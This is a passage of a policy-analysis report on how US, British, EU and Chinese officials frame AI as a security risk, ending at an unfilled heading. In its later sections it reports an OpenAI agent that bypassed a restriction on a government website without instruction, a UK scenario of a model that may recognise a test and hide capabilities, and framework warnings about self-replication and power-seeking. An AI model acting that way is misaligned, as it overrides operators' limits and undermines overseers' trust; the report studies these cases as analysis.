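American officials treated AI as a national security matter under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, but they sometimes differed on what to protect and whom to fear. Their documents also differ in force. A presidential memorandum or executive order instructs federal agencies, a policy plan mostly recommends, and a joint statement by agencies can only inform and urge. Readers can compare these documents by what officials want to protect, whom they hold responsible for the danger, and what they want done.

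### Biden's memorandum of October 2024

Biden signed the first national security memorandum on AI, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on 24 October 2024, a year after requesting one in an executive order. He addressed it to 26 officials, including the heads of the spy agencies and the director of the National Science Foundation.

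He began with the danger that people could misuse AI and the danger that the United States could fall behind. Misused AI "could" threaten national security, strengthen authoritarian governments and weaken democratic institutions, while giving up the country's technological edge "would" greatly harm American security. Both sentences are conditional, so the change of verb is weak evidence by itself that he treated the dangers differently. But the orders that follow make the same distinction, requiring agencies to test whether misuse is likely while allowing them to assume that losing the lead would be harmful.

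The memorandum's published text refers to "strategic competitors" and "foreign states" without naming any. According to the text, foreign states "almost certainly" aim to take the results of American AI research. US intelligence analysts use "almost certainly" for their highest degree of probability. Officials who briefed reporters spoke of rivals such as China, as Miller and Lennett (2024) reported in *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests with Privacy*. The memorandum also has a classified annex on adversaries' use of AI, so the public text may omit names only for the sake of tact.

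Biden also warned that AI systems without protections could cause harm "even without malicious intent", and his definition of AI safety includes accidents and unintended behaviour. He told the AI Safety Institute, then a unit of the Commerce Department, to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests, which depended on the companies' cooperation, were to check whether a model could help with hacking or with chemical and biological weapons, whether it could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", and whether it could automate the development of other models able to do the same. The instruction to test for autonomous malicious behaviour addresses loss of control, although "malicious" implies the kind of intent that Biden had said was not needed for harm.

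Most of what Biden ordered in the memorandum was ordinary government business: faster permits for power lines, new purchasing rules, and dozens of reports with deadlines. Some orders were closer to security work, such as those for the Energy Department to run classified tests of the information AI models can provide about nuclear weapons, and for the intelligence agencies to look harder for spies in the AI industry. Biden also used security to argue for letting skilled foreigners into the country, calling their entry a "national security priority". He suspended no rules and repeatedly limited his instructions to what existing law allowed. The memorandum therefore does not meet the strictest test of securitisation.

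Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the memorandum at the National Defense University and warned that without faster deployment the country risked "squandering our hard-earned lead", according to FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. ‘squandering’ its lead*. FedScoop also quoted Divyansh Kaushik, a technology and security consultant, who thought the memorandum took a very broad view of national security and reflected how the definition had changed over a decade. Wæver had objected to that kind of widening in 1995. Including research grants, visas and electricity in a security document made each of them easier to defend as a security need.

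### The Action Plan of July 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order on his first day back in office, and in July 2025 the White House published its own plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, under the heading "Winning the Race". The plan opens with a statement by Trump that global competitors are racing to exploit AI. He concludes that achieving and keeping "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" is a national security imperative for the United States.

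Biden had wanted the United States to lead too, but he wrote that success would also depend on American leadership in developing effective global norms. The Plan's referent object, the thing to be protected, is America's rank. Unlike norms, dominance cannot be shared, so a country that defines its security as dominance will regard a rival's progress as harmful even if the rival attacks nobody.

*White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) summarises the Plan as a bid for supremacy in a race with China, with pillars for innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. One of the Plan's headings calls for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The introduction, in the copy that Chiang posted, describes the Plan as a "roadmap to victory". In a White House (2025) release, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser,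 called winning the race "non-negotiable".

Rubio's word belongs at the emergency end of the spectrum, where officials no longer debate an issue. However, he wanted to place the goal beyond debate, and the recommended means are mostly deregulation, construction and research funding. The proposal closest to an exceptional measure is that the Pentagon should arrange priority access to private computing power in a national emergency. ChinaTalk's *Trump's AI Action Plan*, a commentary in a newsletter on China and technology, jokingly described this as breaking the glass and commandeering data centres, but the proposal calls for agreements signed with the companies in advance.

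ChinaTalk also noticed that the Plan conflicted with the administration's conduct. The Plan called denying adversaries access to advanced computing a matter of national security, while the government was letting Nvidia sell its H20 AI chip to China. Officials may have thought the chip too weak to matter, or they may have put trade first.

The Plan says little about loss of control. In a passage on interpretability, control and robustness, it acknowledges that researchers poorly understand the inner workings of frontier systems. It presents this mainly as a problem for defence, where lives are at stake and unpredictable systems are hard to use, and it proposes research to address it.

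### Adversaries in the texts of 2026

During 2026 officials wrote more often about thieves and hackers. In an order of 2 June, Trump promised to harden government and private computer systems against "external threats" and to protect American inventions from theft by "adversaries" (White House, 2026). Around the same time he issued another national security memorandum on AI, which directs agencies to adopt AI faster and the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomy in weapons (Rocco, *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*). Later that month the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in a joint call to action that AI was making cyber threats faster, larger and more sophisticated (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026).

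On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made a far more specific accusation, that China-based companies were carrying out "industrial-scale" distillation of American developers' models. Distillation means training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. The NSA (2026) put the accusation in the advisory's title, and *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the advisory names six companies. The harm, though, is the loss of a commercial and technical lead, and the advisory's title concerns how Chinese firms acquire a model's abilities rather than what those abilities might later do.

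### Renaming artificial intelligence

Three weeks later, on the evening of 29 September, Trump changed the official name of the technology by signing an order, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). He had complained at the United Nations on 22 September that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". On the morning of the signing, he told an audience at the launch of a government website, "It's very powerful". MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported both remarks.

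The Hindustan Times printed the full text of Trump's order. In the first section, Trump describes a technological revolution that began in the United States and systems that far exceed what the founders of the field imagined. He says these systems "amplify human ingenuity" and create "limitless opportunities". He therefore orders the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", and to stop acknowledging the old terms in any applicable setting. The instruction covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. It does not change statutes or require agencies to rewrite old regulations, contracts or grants.

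Trump does not mention a danger, an enemy or a protective measure anywhere in the order. He says America is at the forefront but does not say who it is ahead of.

The order uses "Super Intelligence" as a new name for what section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code already defines as artificial intelligence. Congress wrote that definition in 2020, and it covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people, including email spam filters. Researchers use "superintelligence" for something much narrower, which most of them think nobody has yet built. Campaigners who ask the government to ban superintelligence now have to explain that they mean the narrower sense.

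Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a new legal definition, assess whether it should widen or replace the existing one, and list the statutes that would need amending. The adviser had to submit the proposal only to the president, so he could meet the deadline without publishing it. The proposal would not by itself change the 2020 definition, which governs the order until the president acts again or Congress passes a law.

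The order moves the subject from danger to opportunity, so it could be read as desecuritisation, but the rest of the government continued to speak of threats. The September advisory on Chinese companies came out three weeks before Trump signed the order, and within a week of signing it he put the country's intelligence chief in charge of AI policy. Desecuritisation is also meant to restore open argument, and an order about which words officials may use does not do that.

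The order's text reads much more naturally as promotion. The Hindustan Times reported that the administration hoped to improve the public's view of the technology. In a Quinnipiac University poll from that time, 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. "Superintelligence" was an odd name to choose for that purpose, because people who expect AI to kill everyone have used it for years to describe what they fear. Trump complained that the old name made the technology sound fake, not that it made it sound frightening. The order's wording fits either motive, and only drafts, internal messages or testimony from the people who wrote it could show which one mattered.

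The name could also make losing the race seem more serious. "The country that loses the race for super intelligence" sounds like a country in mortal danger, and anyone who accepts Aschenbrenner's argument about military advantage would have to agree. Trump moved towards this framing on 4 October, when he wrote that America must continue to lead the world in something that many people consider bigger than the Industrial Revolution, but he named no rival and described no defeat. The order itself is better read as promotion, and the competitive reading depends on how later speakers use the word. The agencies' statement of 2 December simply replaces "AI" with "SI", and its argument does not depend on the new name.

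### The Super Intelligence Force

In a post on 4 October, Trump announced a group of officials called the Super Intelligence Force. He had promised something like it in a September post replying to people who wanted more safeguards. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* quotes the September post, in which he refused to "hinder or stifle" the industry and said that the government would "cherish it, help it, and watch over it". The government would also be "looking for BAD", using the existing criminal and civil courts.

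Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

The task force first met on 15 October 2026. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports the account Clayton gave the next day and the White House's summary. Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, Kupor one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, are to ensure that AI companies carry out the voluntary accord they signed with Trump in September. The task force has 120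 days, so its report is due in mid-February 2027 if the count began at that meeting.

The members asked the president's council of science advisers to study three areas, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026): cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The third area could cover a system that acts against its makers' wishes, or it could mean only that a company must answer for what its product does, as car makers must.

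Michael's committee will work on ways for AI laboratories to give the government early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". People carry out hacks and use jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards. A model that breaks into another company's computers without instructions might count as a breach or fall under "other issues". It is odd that the White House did not list such cases separately, since that summer's incidents had involved models of this kind. The Hindustan Times adds that the charter, as the press described it, covers whether the law should require laboratories to report such events and what excessive regulation would cost.

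The Paris School studies the daily work of security professionals, so a follower would pay most attention to the chairman's job as an intelligence director. An intelligence director can offer secrecy and staff trained to look for foreign enemies, and the habits of his office may shape AI policy whatever the charter contains. But Clayton, who used to lead the Securities and Exchange Commission, still talks like a financial regulator. He expects the rules to grow out of dialogue with the laboratories and has pointed to the risk-management models of the SEC and the Federal Reserve. He told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. These positions are risk framing or normal politics, although Clayton holds an office built to deal with threats.

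The most vocal demands for stronger action came from the opposition. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that the administration had resisted "meaningful safeguards" without offering a serious alternative for managing national security risks. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. In the usual account of securitisation, the executive declares a threat and asks legislators to let it break rules. Warner, a legislator, instead invoked national security to try to convince the president that new rules were needed.

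### Two warnings on one day

On 2 December 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA published a joint statement about AI and cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, medical records and military messages secret. American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies examined these with the companies and concluded that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. But they still asked industry and government to "expeditiously upgrade" the country's digital infrastructure, according to Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*.

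This is close to a pure example of risk framing. The agencies report a capability, expect it to spread, and want stronger defences in place before it does. They expect cybercriminals and US adversaries to use it, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), but they describe these groups as future users of a common tool. The statement contains no timetable or technical demands.

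The NSA also published an advisory that day for operators of classified and military networks, addressing them as if they were under attack. It said that the new discoveries and the progress of quantum computers together posed a "significant threat", and that operators should "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption and isolate any system they could not fix. The reason, quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, is that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information" to read when they can. The agency gave two accounts of the same discoveries within hours. They do not contradict each other, since a danger can be serious for military secrets and remote for most websites, but a researcher who read only one would misjudge how the NSA frames AI.

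Outsiders cannot check the assessment from either text. The agencies did not reveal which systems were affected, and the firms that had made the discoveries were among those that helped judge the danger. Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced that its models had found a theoretical attack on a type of mathematics used for encryption, with no practical consequences for today's systems. CBS News describes it as a method that quantum computers could use against post-quantum encryption, the kind the agencies want everyone to adopt. If this was one of the discoveries the agencies had in mind, the public would have reason to ask how safe post-quantum encryption is. Hansen and Nissenbaum's term "technification" fits here, since the public has to take the experts' word. The agencies may well be right to keep the details secret, because publishing them could help an attacker.

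Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others endorsed the government's guidance on the same day. WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reported that Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, moved its own deadline forward from 2029 to 2027. That change can be credited to the government's statement only if Cloudflare would otherwise have kept to 2029. Its chief executive attributed the decision to "new information", and the company may have heard about the discoveries before the public did.

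### Which dangers have an adversary

| Danger | Whom officials hold responsible | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the lead in AI | Competitors, and China by name in the 2025 Plan | More computing power, fewer rules, limits on chip exports |
| Theft of American models | Foreign states in 2024, six China-based companies in 2026 | Counter-intelligence, warnings to developers |
| Cyberattacks and broken encryption | Cybercriminals and unnamed adversaries | Faster upgrades, isolation of weak systems |
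| Biological weapons made with AI | Malicious users in general | Tests of models, screening of orders for genetic material |
| Loss of control | Nobody, or the company responsible for the model | Voluntary tests, research, a study, reports of incidents |

Officials are most specific about an adversary when the risk is that the United States will be overtaken or have something stolen. They are vaguer when the danger is more widely shared, and they name no adversary for loss of control. National power comes first in these priorities and humanity hardly appears, which is consistent with Sears's account.

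A danger can lead to government action even without a named enemy. Biden named no state or group that wanted AI for biological weapons, but he gave agencies more detailed orders about such weapons than about most other dangers, including orders for classified tests and work on screening tools. Governments have prepared for biological attacks for decades, and an agency already existed for each task. For loss of control, Biden had to rely on an institute that was less than a year old. Experience with a danger may therefore explain the contents of the last column at least as well as the presence of an adversary. The two explanations are hard to separate using published texts because the dangers governments know best mostly involve enemies.

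## What British, European and Chinese documents say

American officials did not blame loss of control on an adversary and had few measures ready for it. Officials in Britain, the European Union and China did not blame an enemy state either, but they addressed the danger more clearly in their documents and chose very different people to deal with it.

### Britain's papers for the 2023 summit

The British government published three papers on the risks of AI in October 2023, about a week before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It wanted the summit to cover the misuse of AI by "non-state actors", according to its *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. That term includes terrorists and criminals but not hostile governments, which suited Britain because it had invited China.

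The main discussion paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, sorts the dangers into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Its "overarching risk" is that people will stop trusting AI, which would permanently deny them and later generations its benefits. The referent object, or thing to be protected, is therefore partly the future of AI itself, and officials wanted readers to take the dangers seriously so that they could eventually use AI more.

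The paper describes two ways of losing control. In one, people hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper or works better, and the economy comes to depend on it so heavily that taking the decisions back would cost too much. This can happen without anyone intending it, and officials compared it to climate change. In the other, an AI system acts to increase its own influence. It would need both a disposition to do so and the ability to overcome countermeasures. The disposition could come from a goal that the developers never intended, or from one supplied by someone else, such as a terrorist or a person who regards advanced AI as humanity's natural successor. A hostile person could therefore cause a loss of control, so this risk overlaps with misuse.

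Officials called catastrophic loss of control "hotly disputed". They also thought competing developers had too little reason to pay for safety, because society bears much of the harm when something goes wrong. They mainly recommended more research, and said the paper did not represent government policy.

*Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), by the UK Government Office for Science, states that there is "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat if it is misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled. Newspapers picked up this statement, which the annex follows by noting that many experts think such a threat highly unlikely. To pose one, a system would have to outpace the measures against it, gain control over critical systems and prevent people from switching it off. The Journal (2023) reported some of the routes to catastrophe that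 the office's scientists considered, including a self-improving system that works against human interests without oversight.

Someone who makes a securitising move normally claims that a threat exists. The scientists claimed only that nobody had shown the threat didn't exist. That is true of many dangers and could not by itself justify emergency powers, but it does justify research that might rule the danger out.

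The scientists, who had consulted more than 50 experts, questioned the motives of some of the people making the claims, which few governments do when they pass on such warnings. They wrote that many of those who expected human-level AI soon had a commercial interest in it, and that companies needed their models to look powerful to attract investment.

The scientists also wrote five scenarios for 2030 and deliberately left out any that were largely benign. In one, a large company launches a system that it calls artificial general intelligence. The system passes the agreed checks, but the evaluators can't tell whether it recognised the test and hid something. The danger doesn't depend on anyone intending harm, though the scientists mention that bad actors might get hold of the system.

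The annex was labelled "Not a statement of government policy", but the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) repeat its key sentence almost word for word. They do so after stating that current models pose no existential risk and that it is unclear whether anyone could ever build a system able to evade human control to a substantial degree. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, similarly said before the summit that humanity could lose control of AI completely in the most extreme cases, but that people did not need to lose sleep over it.

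### The Bletchley Declaration

The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They agreed that substantial risks could come from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

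In the declaration, the governments gave misuse and loss of control equal weight and named no enemy for either. The declaration says "catastrophic", where the Center for AI Safety's statement had said "extinction". The governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "risk-based policies", which each country could adapt to its own laws. They also wanted regulation to be proportionate and to favour innovation, and none of them promised to stop or delay AI development.

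This is risk framing, which probably explains why so many governments could agree. Some would have refused to sign if the text had named a hostile state, and others if it had demanded a moratorium. But the framing also meant that a government could sign without changing its plans.

### From safety to security

Britain set up an AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit to test frontier models. At first it covered risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme possibility of losing control of AI completely. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had since taken office, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, whose audience is largely defence ministers, diplomats and generals.

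The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images. It also stressed work with the defence ministry's laboratory and the national security community. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle spoke of protecting citizens from people who would use AI "against our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". The release mentions criminals, hackers and weapon makers but not loss of control.

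Kyle nevertheless insisted that the institute's work would not change, and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. Both claims are hard to reconcile with the subjects the institute dropped. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new remit a significant departure from the original. Experts quoted in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* thought the government was turning from safety to national security.

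The critics were right about bias, but the evidence suggests they were wrong about loss of control. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but also said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons technology committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. He credited the warning to an international report led by Yoshua Bengio and said that Britain must not ignore it.

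He listed human enemies in the press release but gave Parliament a fuller account, perhaps because he thought voters understand fraud better than misaligned machines. Someone who read only the press release would conclude that the government was no longer concerned about loss of control.

On the day of the letter, Kyle also made a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025). He wanted "the democratic world rallying together" to keep its lead in AI, and he promised that the institute would test models from any country and share its research with allies. At Bletchley, his predecessors had instead sought a shared understanding with everyone who attended, including China.

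### How work on loss of control continued

The institute's later work supports Kyle's letter. In a December 2025 report on trends in frontier AI, its researchers found early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy, though only in tightly controlled experiments, and saw no harmful spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. They thought such capabilities needed tracking early. By January 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models and was running a project to fund up to £15 million of research on keeping advanced systems controllable, according to a government reply in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026).

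A House of Lords Library briefing quotes a warning by the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, that "non-human, autonomous AI systems" might one day escape human supervision. In a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a peer cited this alongside the institute's warning of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" in the worst case. The MI5 chief deals mostly with spies and terrorists, so it is notable that he was extending his agency's attention to a non-human danger it has no established way of monitoring.

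Routine British government documents described the danger less dramatically. In a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) reported that the technology department's register of AI risks included loss-of-control scenarios. The National Risk Register, which guides emergency planning, classed AI as a "chronic risk", meaning a long-term challenge. When an MP asked how departments were coordinating their preparations for loss of control, AI minister Narayan (2026), in an answer also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, said that many experts took the possibility seriously and pointed to the institute's research. These documents fit risk framing closely, because officials had listed the danger, assigned responsibility for it and asked scientists to study it.

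### Burnham's tipping point

British language about AI risk became more urgent in the second half of 2026. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, told the Commons in September that AI posed "risks to our national security" but could also help keep the country safe (LBC, *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that his government refused to support a backbencher's bill to ban the development of superintelligence, but was considering narrower measures against national security risks.

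In October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, described a real case in which an OpenAI agent looking for information about Australian spending on medicines met a restriction on a government website and found another way in. Its task was harmless and nobody had told it to break the rules. LBC's *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines* quotes Narayan as concluding that a breach of Britain's own cyber defences was likely, "if not inevitable". The 2023 discussion paper had pointed to recommendation and medical algorithms that caused harm in unexpected ways, whereas Narayan could cite an intrusion, although the harm was small.

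On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, which had concluded, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute also wrote that the prospect of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had come much closer in recent months, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

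In 2023, the scientists could not rule out a threat to humanity's existence. By 2026, the institute believed, with a large margin of doubt, that there was a real danger, but its letter referred only to "potentially significant consequences for harm". The institute was more confident about a less extreme claim, so the two documents do not show that British scientists had come to expect extinction.

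10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out Burnham's proposal for an international "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The compact would have four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check developers' work; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair.

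"A line in the sand" is a phrase for a leader facing an aggressor, but the measures are inspection, disclosure and negotiation, with a summit a year away. Burnham said that he did not want to be alarmist and that the world could not wait for the summit. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasted his position with that of Trump, who has dismissed international guardrails and made winning the race against China a priority.

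Burnham also pointed to a more familiar danger, a cyberattack that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before. The attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. The government could act alone against such attacks. It promised to pass a bill requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and it had budgeted another £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham's firmest domestic commitments therefore dealt mainly with attackers, while control over AI depended on an agreement he had yet to negotiate.

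### The European Union's systemic risk

Before any of these British texts appeared, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence about the "risk of extinction from AI" in her annual speech to the European Parliament in September 2023 (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). She then called for guardrails, better governance and innovation, and offered start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers to train their models. That offer suggests she did not expect extinction soon. She used the warning to show that AI mattered, then proposed ordinary policy.

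The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses a different term, "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the European market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on a model.

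The Act discusses loss of control in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain the binding law but create no duties themselves. Recital 110 repeats almost exactly a phrase about intentional misuse and unintended issues of control from the non-binding Bletchley Declaration, issued a few months earlier. It then lists other dangers, including weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and models that copy themselves.

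If a developer uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetical operations to train a model, the law presumes that the model has the capabilities that create systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the presumption is wrong. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, the developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties apply without proof that the model is hostile or that anyone wants to misuse it. The Commission can fine a developer that fails to meet them up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

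A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Every signatory must examine four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For each risk, the company describes how the harm could happen, tests the model, decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, and reports its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. If the risk is unacceptable, the company should not go ahead.

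That last commitment could stop a product launch, which Burnham's four guardrails would not do. But the company makes the first judgement about its own model. Compliance departments now have to document the risk of a catastrophe that von der Leyen had listed alongside nuclear war. This makes the danger easier to govern, because an official can ask for a missing test result, but also easier to underestimate, because people can mistake complete paperwork for evidence that a system is safe.

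Bareis and colleagues are suspicious of the change for another reason. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, found many bold claims with little support, and worry that such claims distract regulators from present harms. As evidence of political influence, they cite von der Leyen's speech and Bengio's appointment to chair one of the working groups that drafted the code. The appointment is good evidence that people worried about loss of control helped write the duties, but weaker evidence of distraction, since most of the AI Act deals with present uses such as hiring, credit and policing.

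The EU's legal powers also help explain its language. Its treaties leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. But the Commission has broad powers over the single market, and "systemic risk" describes a catastrophe in terms that a market regulator can act on.

### Anquan and the fear of falling behind

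The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese official who writes about AI *anquan* may mean a model that fails, an attack on a network or a danger to Communist Party rule, and only the context shows which. Kyle's change from "Safety" to "Security" would be lost in Chinese unless the translator used a different word. The ambiguity also affects comparisons of word networks in European, American and Chinese policy texts, because the translator has to choose between "safety" and "security" in the English version.

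Jinghan Zeng, a scholar of Chinese politics, applied the Copenhagen School's theory to China in his 2021 article "Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China". He read Chinese policy and official discourse on AI and argued that the central government was securitising the technology to mobilise a domestic audience of local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public.

Even in a one-party state, China's central government has to persuade local officials to spend money on AI and private companies to build it, because orders alone do not guarantee enthusiasm. Zeng found that security arguments worked well because China has been anxious about technological weakness since its defeats by industrial powers in the nineteenth century. The party's concern for its own survival and the rivalry with the United States strengthened these arguments.

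In Zeng's account, the threat is mainly that China will have too little AI. This claim justifies faster development, so it resembles American talk of an AI race more than anything in the British papers. Zeng also warned that securitisation could undermine China's own aims. If Beijing calls AI a matter of national security, foreign governments have a reason to keep Chinese companies out of their networks and their own chips out of China.

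His argument about the audience is harder to test than his other arguments. A city that announces an AI plan may have accepted the security argument, or its officials may want subsidies and promotion. Open refusal is rare in China, so a city's compliance is poor evidence that its officials were persuaded. The article also appeared before ChatGPT and before Chinese officials wrote much about AI escaping human control.

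China's national cybersecurity standards committee first issued its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The framework warned that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. British officials had called a similar scenario "hotly disputed". The framework included it with less hedging, in a long list of more ordinary problems such as biased data and leaks of personal information.

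The second version, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of the framework's guiding principles. It also uses "loss of control" for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which counts as misuse in this report. The remedies are mostly technical and managerial: grading systems by risk, testing them, and ensuring that people can intervene. The framework guides developers and later standards but is not a law.

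The framework mentions foreign adversaries only under supply chains. The 2024 version says that "certain countries" use export restrictions to disrupt the global supply of AI components, but it does not connect those countries to loss of control. China and the United States thus each had a rival to blame for lost chips or stolen models, but not for the risk of losing control of AI.

In September 2026 the Chinese Foreign Ministry objected to "fearmongering" about AI. The objection can be read as an attempt at desecuritisation, since using that word is a way to deny that there is an emergency and ask the audience to calm down. It also accuses somebody of spreading fear on purpose. Beijing had a material interest in calmer talk because American officials had used the danger of Chinese AI to justify export controls. Whether the attempt succeeds depends on foreign audiences, and those who already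 distrust Beijing have little reason to accept its reassurance.

The ministry's objection seems to conflict with a national framework that describes machines seizing control from humans, but the two are compatible if the government wants specialists to manage the danger and foreign politicians to stop dramatising it. Leaving the issue to specialists would still not meet Hansen and Nissenbaum's test for desecuritisation.

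### Where each government places the danger

| Text | Whom or what officials cast as the source | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2023 | Malicious users, competition between developers, systems with unintended goals | Researchers and governments together |
| Britain, February 2025 | Criminals and hackers in the press release; models as well in the letter to Parliament | The institute, the Home Office and defence scientists |
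| Britain, November 2026 | AI that improves itself without people; attackers who use AI | The G20, developers and independent experts |
| European Union, 2024 and 2025 | The most capable models | The companies that supply them |
| China, as Zeng read it in 2021 | Technological weakness and foreign rivals | Local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public |
| China, 2024 and 2025 frameworks | Faults in the technology, people who abuse it, and countries that block supplies | Developers, service providers and users |

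The EU comes closest to holding anyone responsible for loss of control. It places duties on developers and can fine them, though it does not call them enemies. Britain's warnings are more vivid, but it has less power over the companies because its institute tests models by agreement. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute was working with the company and had just tested OpenAI's most powerful model before release. If a British minister treated developers as the threat, Britain could lose the access to models that its warnings depend on.

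Chinese documents describe AI both as protection against foreign pressure and as a technology that might one day escape the nation's control. An official who takes both claims seriously has to develop AI quickly and also restrain it, and the framework gives no rule for choosing when these aims conflict. British ministers face a milder form of the same problem. Kyle announced the institute's new focus on security in the same press release as an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow.

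## What AI developers say

Governments learn much of what they know about frontier AI from the companies that build it, and the heads of those companies are among those who warn about it most. Developers frame the dangers differently for different audiences. They stress rivalry with China when advising Washington on policy, thresholds and safeguards in technical safety documents, and the future of humanity in essays and speeches.

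### Advice to Washington

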